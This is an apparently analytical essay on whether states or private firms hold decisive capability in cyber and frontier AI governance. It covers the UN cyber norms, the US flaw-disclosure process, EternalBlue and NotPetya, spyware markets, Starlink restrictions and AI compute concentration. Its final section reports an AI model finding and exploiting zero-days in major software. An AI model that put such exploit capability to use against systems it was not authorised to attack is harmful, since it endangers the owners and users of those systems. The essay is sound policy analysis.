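# Private firms and states as holders of decisive capability in cyber and frontier AI governance

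## What it means to hold a decisive capability, in cyber and in AI

A government that promises not to launch cyberattacks on hospitals can keep its promise by restraining its own soldiers and intelligence officers, who would carry out the attacks and who answer to it. Keeping a promise of safe frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) depends mostly on companies, because private firms train those models, run them and choose when to release them. A government that signs such a promise in good faith may therefore still have most of the work to do in getting those firms to comply.

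A decisive capability is the ability to cause or withhold the harm that a rule is meant to prevent, so the rule's success depends on whoever holds it. One way to find the holder is to suppose that everyone who agreed to the rule keeps it, and then ask whether the harm can still happen. If every state kept a promise not to break into hospital networks, attacks by states would stop but attacks by criminals could continue. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, begin their list of present-day cyberattacks with ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files for money and have shut down hospitals. Who holds the decisive capability therefore depends on the rule. States hold it for a rule against state attacks, but they share it with criminals for the wider rule that everyone should leave hospitals alone.

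If every state promised not to build dangerous AI models and kept its word, much less would change, because frontier AI companies would not be parties to the promise.

### Four questions about holding

A state or a company can "hold" a capability in several senses, and people who disagree about governments and AI companies may have different senses in mind. Four questions distinguish these senses. This division was made for this comparison and has no legal standing.

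1. Who can build it? This covers money, staff, equipment and know-how, including the ability to build the thing again after losing it.
2. Whose property does it run on? Somebody owns the computers, cables and software, and an owner can inspect them, refuse service or hand records to a court.
3. Who decides on its use? A commander orders a cyber operation; a chief executive approves the release of a model.
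4. Who can stop it? Whoever gave the order can usually withdraw it, but others may be able to end the use against that person's will.

Sometimes one holder is the answer to all four questions, but often the answers differ. When an intelligence agency breaks into a hospital's network, the agency has built or bought its tools and decides when to use them, but the tools do their damage on the hospital's machines. The agency can call off the operation, and the maker of the hospital's software can, in effect, do the same by repairing the flaw the agency used to get in.

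The answers can also differ in AI, where one party may build a capability and another may want to decide how it is used. Early in 2026, for example, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued publicly over military use after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that the military keep Claude out of lethal decisions and mass domestic surveillance. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, mentions the dispute as a sign that civilian and military debates about AI are merging.

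### The UN's work on cyber since the 1990s

The rules for state conduct in cyberspace come largely from the United Nations, which uses the term ICTs (information and communications technologies) for what most people call "cyber". At the end of the 1990s, the General Assembly expressed concern that these technologies could be used for purposes inconsistent with international stability. In 2001 it asked for a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small committee of specialists from selected states. Six of these groups had met by 2021, and four produced agreed reports.

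*Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, begins its account of the norms with the second UN Group of Governmental Experts. In 2010, that group reported that states lacked a shared understanding of which norms applied to their use of information and communications technologies, and recommended that they discuss the issue. In 2013, the third group concluded that international law applies to this field as it does elsewhere.

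The fourth group had the most lasting influence. Experts from 20 states, including China, Russia and the United States, met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and agreed on eleven norms of responsible state behaviour. The norms are set out in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015), and the General Assembly, without a vote, called on all member states to be guided by that report.

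The promise about hospitals rests on the norm that a state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. States should also not attack the emergency teams that deal with computer break-ins in other countries, or use their own teams for attacks. Three norms concern a state's conduct at home. It should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts, it should protect its own critical infrastructure, and it should respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's infrastructure is under attack. Under four more norms, states should cooperate on stability, help one another prosecute criminals and terrorists, weigh all the relevant information after an incident, and respect human rights online.

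Under the remaining two items, states should take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain for ICT products trustworthy and should encourage responsible reporting of software flaws. Companies make most of those products, so states need their cooperation on both items, even though the list addresses only states.

The norms also have limits. They are voluntary and non-binding, and the experts wrote that the norms were not meant to prohibit action otherwise consistent with international law. The infrastructure norm covers only a state's activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", and it does not name hospitals. The experts invited states to say, if they wished, which infrastructure they considered critical. Healthcare has since become a regular subject. Delegations at a UN meeting in July 2026 named it among the sectors under attack, according to a meeting summary in UNIDIR's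 *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

Between 2018 and 2021 the UN ran the sixth GGE alongside an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which any member state could join. Both acknowledged the commitment to the eleven norms and left room for new ones, and the GGE added guidance on implementing the existing ones. A second OEWG followed from 2021 to 2025. Kastelic recounts that an argument over what to do next dominated its later sessions. Most states that spoke thought the existing norms were sufficient and wanted to put them into practice. Fewer wanted new norms or binding law, and Russia, with several co-sponsors, submitted a concept for a UN convention.

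The states did agree on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which is the standing UN forum on ICT security. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary on 20–24 July 2026, under Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN. Its mandate covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity development. It runs in five-year cycles, with plenaries and thematic groups in the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* dates the first review to 2030. One thematic group will work on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and the other on the basic capacities that states need to protect it. Both are due to meet for the first time in December 2026.

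EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the Mechanism inherited the long-running dispute over new law and a consensus rule that gives every state a de facto veto. Under the participation rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, only member states may negotiate and make decisions. Companies and other non-state participants, which the UN calls stakeholders, may advise, but states dispute which of them may attend.

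### Frontier AI: training, weights and release

The UN's general work on AI is much younger and relies on two bodies. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess the science without prescribing policy. The United Nations (2026) describes the second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as a platform for all governments and relevant stakeholders to discuss cooperation. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and one of its two co-chairs, Ambassador López, also chairs the Global Mechanism.

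The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) lists computing power, data and engineering talent as the main inputs to AI production. Access to existing frontier models is becoming another input, because AI developers (the companies that train these models, also called labs) increasingly need them to produce the next generation.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. In training, computers run text, code or images through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and change the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over an enormous amount of data. Further training shapes how the model responds to instructions and works through problems. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more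 than a university laboratory or a small ministry can afford.

The result, though, is a file of weights, which costs next to nothing to copy compared with producing it. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model without its maker. This matters for the four questions because very few organisations can build a frontier model, but many more could use one if the weights got out, and the maker could no longer stop them.

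A developer can keep a finished model for internal use, where only its staff work with the model, for instance to write code or help build its successor. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. The developer can also offer restricted access to chosen customers, testers or government bodies, or make a public release to anyone who signs up. In all three cases, the weights usually stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users send requests to the model there. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model.

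People also use "release" for a different act, publishing the weights, which lets others download, run and alter the model. The United Nations panel rates an open-weight developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none", and a closed-weight developer's as "maximum but currently insufficient". Open weights appeal to governments, particularly those without a frontier company at home, because sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer cannot revoke access.

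Companies already exercise some self-restraint. The panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict deployment of models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but the developers set those thresholds themselves, without a standard test or outside check. The panel also reports that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and access.

### The thesis and its rival

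The thesis to test is that rules made by states for states fit cyber better than they fit AI, because different actors hold the decisive capability. A government that accepts the eleven cyber norms controls the conduct at issue, at least in the case of state attacks, whereas a government that accepts a rule on frontier AI is accepting a rule about conduct that mostly happens in companies, some of them in other countries. This thesis is comparative, so a person can accept it and still think that the eleven norms have done little good.

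Chesterman illustrates the difficulty with the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024. In it, the states committed to making their digital legislation comply with international law, including human rights law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies and developers to respect human rights.

The rival view is that home states still control the companies. A company's home state is the one under whose law it exists and mainly operates. A developer needs chips, electricity, data centres and customers, and its home government can act on all of these. Chesterman, who puts great weight on private power, agrees that states can regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose costs. He also finds that frontier firms are concentrated in a few jurisdictions. This helps the rival view, because an agreement among a few governments might cover most of the frontier.

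AI would not be the first privately made product that states have regulated. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, limited chemicals that companies manufactured, and Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. On this reading, a company controls frontier AI only as long as its home state allows it to.

Companies build frontier models and keep the weights, which is compatible with both views. The views differ on who decides how a model is used and who can stop its use. A home state's legal power over a developer might let it control the model before harm occurs, or only punish the company afterwards.

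## Cyber: states attack, companies own the networks

A state's intelligence agency usually starts a hacking operation by looking for a flaw in a commercial product, such as Windows, a popular phone or a common brand of router, because the target runs much the same software as everyone else. A flaw the maker does not know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The agency writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break into the machine, and adds a second program to copy or destroy files. Both travel over cables, servers and cloud accounts that belong to companies, and the operators often rent or hijack other people's computers to hide their location.

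Armed forces also depend on private property for their defence. Kenneth Rapuano, a former US assistant secretary of defense quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *2024 Index of US Military Strength* (2024), warned that his department's missions relied on ports, airfields and energy systems it did not own, and that adversaries would probably target them.

### Keep the flaw or report it

An agency that finds a zero-day can either report it to the product's maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret for spying. It cannot do both for long, because the fix also closes the flaw on the target's machine. Keeping the flaw secret leaves the agency's own country open to anyone else who finds it, and AI models that search code for flaws make a second finder more likely.

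The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), named for the interests, or "equities", that different agencies have in a flaw. The Obama administration set it up, and the Trump administration published the VEP's charter on 15 November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the publication to growing concern that the government was hoarding flaws and had lost control of classified hacking tools, which others then used in large attacks.

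Under the charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw sends it to a secretariat with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017) notes that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, runs the secretariat. Other agencies with a stake have five working days to agree or object. If they cannot settle a disagreement, the case goes to a review board with members from the intelligence and defence agencies and from civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The board votes if it cannot reach consensus, and the losing agency can appeal to the National Security Council.

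The board has four kinds of interest to weigh:

- defence: how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely it is that somebody else will find the flaw;
- operations: what the flaw is worth to spies, police and soldiers, and whether they have another way in;
- commerce: what happens to the government's relations with industry if its silence comes out;
- diplomacy: what happens to its relations with other countries.

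If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders at least once a year. The board can also choose something in between, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or quietly warning an ally.

The agencies do lose something in this process. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes the government's claim to have "given up some really exquisite capabilities" through disclosure. The NSA said in 2015 that it had reported more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure is hard to interpret, since the agency did not say how long it had used the flaws first, and one flaw in Windows can matter more than dozens in obscure programs. Software makers have no seat on the board. Under the charter, confidentiality agreements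 with private partners may also limit disclosure, so a firm that sells the government an exploit can sometimes keep the software's maker from learning about the flaw.

### EternalBlue, 2017

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. An attacker could send a specially built message to a machine and run code there without anyone clicking on anything. This made it well suited to a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that people inside the agency had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

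By then the NSA had lost control of EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had been publishing NSA tools since August 2016. According to the same press account, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread using EternalBlue, followed on 12 May. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. In England the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the UK health department later put the cost at £92 million. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

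NotPetya, on 27 June, did more damage. The attackers broke into the small Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes, and sent their code out as a software update. Once inside a network, the code spread using EternalBlue and passwords it collected from infected machines. It displayed a ransom note, but victims had no working way to get their files back. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. A White House estimate put the worldwide total at about $10 billion. In February 2018 Britain and the United States attributed the attack to the Russian military. Russia denied responsibility.

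The answers to the four questions changed at almost every stage:

| Stage | Who could build it? | Whose property did it run on? | Who decided on its use? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA keeps the flaw | The NSA | Microsoft's software on its customers' computers | The NSA | The NSA, by holding back or by telling Microsoft |
| Microsoft issues a repair, 14 March | The NSA; the thieves already had a copy | The same | The NSA and the thieves | Microsoft, together with each owner who installed the repair |
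| The Shadow Brokers publish it, 14 April | Anyone able to adapt the code | The same | Anyone with a copy | Owners who installed the repair |
| WannaCry, 12 May | North Korean hackers, with NSA code | Computers of hospitals, firms and households | North Korea, according to the US and UK | Owners, and a researcher who found an off switch |
| NotPetya, 27 June | Russian military hackers, with NSA code | A Ukrainian firm's update servers, then company networks worldwide | Russia, according to the US and UK | Owners, but only in part |

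The NSA could have ended the danger at any time before the theft, but afterwards it could do little more than warn Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch but could not make people install it, and many had not done so by May. NotPetya could also infect patched computers by using an administrator's password stolen from an unpatched one on the same network. WannaCry slowed because Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at a private security firm, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address before it ran, and registered the address. Copies of the worm that could reach it then shut themselves off.

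If the attributions are right, states carried out both attacks, two years after the UN experts agreed on the eleven norms. The infrastructure norm at least applied to the kind of actor that launched NotPetya, and the norm on reporting software flaws was relevant to the NSA's choice.

### What an owner can do

A government can ask for a repair like Microsoft's but can rarely make one itself. Normally only the maker has the source code, the update channel and the digital signature that customers' machines will accept. Network owners also see attacks early, because the attacks happen on their equipment. They can close accounts, switch off servers that hackers rent from them, and stop serving a customer altogether.

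Companies sometimes need a state's permission to disrupt an attack. In April 2022, Microsoft took over seven internet domains that a Russian military hacking group was using against Ukrainian targets, after a US court gave it permission. Police and prosecutors can also seize servers, but if the servers are abroad, they need help from another government or from the company that runs them.

Companies have used most of these powers in the war in Ukraine. About an hour before the full invasion of 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network belonging to Viasat, an American company whose customers included the Ukrainian military. The attack also cut remote access to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Microsoft said that it had detected new destructive software on Ukrainian networks hours before the first missiles, warned the government, and updated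 its antivirus program within three hours. Ukraine had changed its law a week earlier so that ministries could store data outside their own buildings, and Microsoft and Amazon helped to move much of this data to data centres elsewhere in Europe. No agreement between states obliged the companies to help.

Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, has been the most important service militarily. Musk said in 2023 that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, because he believed Ukraine wanted to use it to attack the Russian fleet. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the same year that the company had acted to limit the use of Starlink on drones.

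On the morning of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian terminals of Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connection when they moved faster than about 160 km/h, and in some cases at about 72 km/h. Nobody would admit to having imposed the limit. Mediasat's *Starshield works again in Ukraine, but who restricted it is unclear* (2026) reports that several missions failed, and that the Defence Ministry saw the worst effects on medium-range strikes, front-line logistics and the interception of aircraft and drones. An interceptor that loses its link at 160 km/h cannot catch Russia's jet-powered drones, which fly faster than that.

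Officials announced prematurely on 15 October that service was back to normal. President Trump said on 22 October that the problem was over, but Ukrainian officials reported continuing limits the next day, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). Ukraine's Defence Ministry did not record stable connections above 400 km/h until 24 October.

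Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limits on it were up to the US military and ultimately the president. He contrasted it with commercial Starlink, which SpaceX controls, and said Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive strikes. An unnamed senior US official denied that the administration had anything to do with the limits. *Ukraine's Starlink satellite speeds restored after a week of front-line disruption* (Blann and Morton, 2026) adds that Trump said the decision was not his and that Musk was not to blame either. Vice President Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, while the secretaries of state and defense denied any involvement. *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper Sega, says that Musk eventually accepted part of the responsibility, but other coverage does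 not confirm this.

On 12 November President Zelensky said that the Starlink speed limit was back, at 161 km/h along the whole front line. Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026) reproduces a post in which he called the limit systematic and said that some Russian strikes had got through because interceptors were too slow. Ukrainian officials suspect American pressure over peace talks but have not shown who gave the order.

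The episode is hard to count as evidence for either side of the argument about companies and states. Starshield may belong to the US government, but some of its traffic runs over the larger Starlink network, which SpaceX operates. The company may have cut the service on its own initiative, or its home state may have used it to do so. In either case, Ukraine could only complain and look for another supplier.

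### Do states really hold the offence?

Companies also hold offensive cyber capability, and many governments buy their hacking tools from them. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have done so. The best-known product, Pegasus from the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone and read its messages. A government without its own programmers can rent this kind of capability.

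Rules that cover spyware manufacturers may not cover the middlemen who sell their products. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) summarises work by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that describes more than 500 entities in the spyware market, spread over more than 40 countries. Brokers and resellers add 10 to 15 per cent to the price of an exploit and make possible sales that export controls would otherwise block. In 2021, Bangladesh bought from a reseller for the makers of Predator spyware, through a broker described as a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands.

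Spyware companies therefore complicate the first of the four questions more than the third. They build the capability, but a government customer usually picks the target. Google's threat researchers counted 75 zero-days exploited in 2024 and could identify the kind of attacker behind 34 of them. Government spies and customers of spyware vendors together accounted for more than half of those 34.

Contractors also work inside state programmes. Files leaked in February 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese company, showed it competing for hacking work from police and security agencies. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker. Trenchant had made the components for the United States and its allies. As with EternalBlue, the US government could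 not control where the tools went.

Criminals can operate without a government customer and usually without a zero-day, since stolen passwords and unpatched machines are often enough. The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 delayed payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the United States and exposed the data of about 190 million people. Some criminal groups also act as proxies, working for a state or with its tolerance. Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026) recommends that allied governments combine prosecutions, joint sanctions on the firms that supply proxies with infrastructure, and disruption operations. The advice is based on the assumption that states will not restrain their proxies voluntarily.

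Companies mostly lack permission to attack. US computer-crime law forbids private victims to "hack back", which means retaliating by breaking into computers they don't own. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in August 2025 would loosen the ban by letting the president issue letters of marque, the old licences for private warships, to private parties to act against cybercriminals. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an association of technology companies that have promised not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses, says in its *Year 8 Report* that governments are also building up their own offensive capabilities. If states began to license private attacks widely, the claim that states hold the offence would become weaker, although governments would still have a say over who may attack.

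States still carry out most large operations that combine spying, destruction and military force, and they are the main source of demand for most commercial spyware. But the claim that states are the main attackers is false for ransomware and only partly true for tools.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the trade in "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a phrase that covers spyware, software flaws and hackers for hire. Participants feared that these tools would be abused to target journalists, activists and politicians. They also worried that the market rewards people for hoarding flaws instead of getting them fixed, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

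The first result was a code for governments, which a conference in Paris adopted in April 2025. Twenty-five states backed it at first, and 27 have now signed. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* accepts that such tools can have legitimate uses and defines irresponsible use as use that threatens security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace. It offers governments non-binding policy options for buying, using and regulating the tools.

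On 11 November 2026, 14 governments endorsed a second document, a set of guidelines for companies that develop, sell or finance intrusion tools. According to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026), these companies should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. They should also "consider" remedies for victims. The guidelines set no penalty for companies that ignore them, so any pressure would have to come from governments, which buy the tools and license their export.

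About a third of the 43 countries represented endorsed the text, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Israel and India, where important vendors are based, do not take part in the process. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights group, said civil society had asked for more, including mandatory kill switches, which would let vendors disable their products after selling them (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

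Critics also object that the process does not cover tools that governments make for themselves, such as EternalBlue. A proposal published in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, would include state-made tools and set up an accountability mechanism. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, whom Panagiotopoulos interviewed, doubts that governments would accept such a mechanism. Many governments, particularly those with smaller intelligence services, consider the tools they buy important to their security. Paulus does credit the drafting of the code with starting new debates inside governments.

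The evidence on results is thin and discouraging. In 2026, the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a research group, presented a study to Ukraine's parliament. According to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, the study found little evidence that any country that signed the code had changed how it handled intrusion tools. Spyware firms still operated or kept equipment in seven signatory states. Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* lists four of the seven (France, Germany, Italy and the United States) among the 14 states that endorsed the industry guidelines, but not Greece, Hungary or Ireland.

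That finding deserves some caution. The presence of spyware companies is a weak sign that a signatory has broken its word, because the code was only about a year old and does not ask governments to expel them. The Tech Accord's members also have a stake in the issue, since spyware vendors attack their products. But a better measurement may not be possible yet. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, another US think tank, told Starks that countries are taking steps at home but that there is no clear way to track those steps.

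The same Ukrainian study found that 21 of the 31 largest producers of commercial spying tools work outside international regulatory mechanisms, according to dev.ua's *Two-thirds of the largest producers of cyber-espionage tools are outside international control*. Even if every signatory complied fully, those producers would still be free to sell elsewhere.

Owners of the attacked products have also dismantled spyware servers, hardened devices, warned targeted users and filed lawsuits, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Cyber mercenaries*. In October 2025, for example, WhatsApp won a US court order barring NSO Group from targeting its users. The association concedes that none of this has slowed the market's growth. When one company secures its product, a vendor can still look for flaws in another company's.

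### How many states

No reliable census of offensive programmes exists, because governments keep them secret. The most useful recent figure is 37 states with cyber units or commands, from a 2022 study cited in a Chatham House paper on offensive cyber operations. According to the paper, these units have different mandates, and other states may have capabilities they have not acknowledged. The count could also be too high for some purposes, since a unit may do mostly defensive work.

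Older estimates are of similar size. UNIDIR's *Cybersecurity and Cyberwarfare*, a review of public documents from 133 states first published in 2011, found that 33 included cyberwarfare in their military planning. US intelligence chiefs told the Senate in January 2017 that more than 30 states were developing offensive cyberattack capabilities. These figures measure different things, so the difference between 33 and 37 does not show how much the number has grown. *The Cyber Arms Watch*, a database of such programmes, deals with the secrecy by recording what states declare separately from what outsiders believe they have.

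The definition matters more than the exact count. Chatham House excludes spying from its definition of offensive operations, but a count of states that can break into a phone would have to include the roughly 100 that have bought tools to do it. An agreement on destructive attacks by states would therefore need to hold among at least three dozen governments. An agreement on hacking tools in general would need to include about a hundred governments, plus the companies that supply them.

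## Frontier AI: what a few companies hold that governments do not

A list of frontier AI programmes would be much shorter than the list of cyber units, and companies would run nearly all of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6 per cent. Companies and universities jointly made five more, and universities alone made one. American organisations had a part in 50 of the models, Chinese organisations in 30 and South Korean ones in five. OpenAI made the most, with 19 models, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11.

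These figures cover a wider group than the frontier. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the underlying list, picks models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or citations, so a small specialised model can qualify. Its estimate of how much computing power the top frontier developers use covered five companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. All five are American or have an American parent, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Several Chinese developers are close behind. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points on the Stanford report's measure, according to Quartz. Between five and a dozen companies train frontier models, depending on how the frontier is defined, and almost all of them are in the United States or China.

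### Why government laboratories fell behind

In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI with 200,000 AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 such machines and estimates that the hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, and El Capitan has 22 per cent of Colossus's computing performance. Across the dataset, companies' share of AI computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent.

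The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so its estimate of the private share could be off. Companies publicise their machines less often than governments do, so including the missing ones would probably raise the private share. The dataset would also miss a secret government machine, but one as large as Colossus would be difficult to hide because it would draw about as much electricity as 250,000 American households.

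In a later count based on who has acquired the chips, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

The main reason is that companies have customers. Pilz and colleagues describe a loop in which early commercial models attracted investment, which paid for larger machines, which produced better models that brought in more users and investment. A government laboratory gets money for a research computer but has no sales to pay for the next one. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget and more than 80 times the cost of El Capitan. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports projected capital spending by the largest cloud companies of $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027.

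Money also buys companies chips and staff. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip, and the big cloud companies place the largest orders. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The ordinary US civil service pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year.

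Companies have a less clear advantage in data, because governments can also collect the public internet. But governments lack records of how people use a finished product, such as which answers they accept, which code they correct, and where the model gets stuck halfway through a job. OpenAI serves around a billion users. Intelligence agencies have plenty of data, but intercepted messages are a poor substitute for this feedback.

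The figures show that no government laboratory is known to be building frontier models at the companies' scale today. The United States and China could both afford to build one, but it would take them several years, and they would have to hire staff from the companies and compete with them for chips.

### Rented machines

Some companies that build frontier models do not own the computers they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the five developers was using in December 2025. The unit is the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and the ranges are wide because the companies disclose little.

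| Developer | Estimated use, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Who owns the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mostly cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mostly cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
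| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX, which also rents capacity to others |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, and Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, a direct competitor. A provider could in principle switch off a customer's model. Counting the hardware's owners as holders of the capability therefore adds a few more companies to the list, but they are also American.

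The five developers together were using about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI estimates exist worldwide. Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers, although their share is rising. A government that needed chips quickly could therefore find some that no frontier developer is using, but it would mostly be renting them from the same cloud companies.

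Governments also have trouble finding out what the developers have. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of their most resource-intensive models. Officials who want to know what a new model can do must ask the developer or test the model themselves, and they usually need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

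### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for hacking, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and acting without supervision. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had already fixed in a newer version, into working exploits. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

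When users directed it to, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The company had reports of thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Human experts hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases.

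Outsiders had to take much of this on trust in April. Software makers had repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws, and Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of nearly all the rest so that nobody could exploit them. But they published digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports, which will let readers confirm later that Anthropic had the findings when it claimed to.

Anthropic was now in a position much like the NSA's before EternalBlue leaked, except that it knew of thousands of software flaws instead of one. It reported them to the software's makers, as its own policy required. The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process binds only government agencies, so Anthropic did not have to follow it.

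Deciding who should have access to the model was harder, because it could keep finding new flaws for anyone who had it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a selected group so that they could repair important software before other developers' models caught up. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

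On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. By then the first group had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company had consulted the US government for several weeks before the expansion, but said it selected the members itself.

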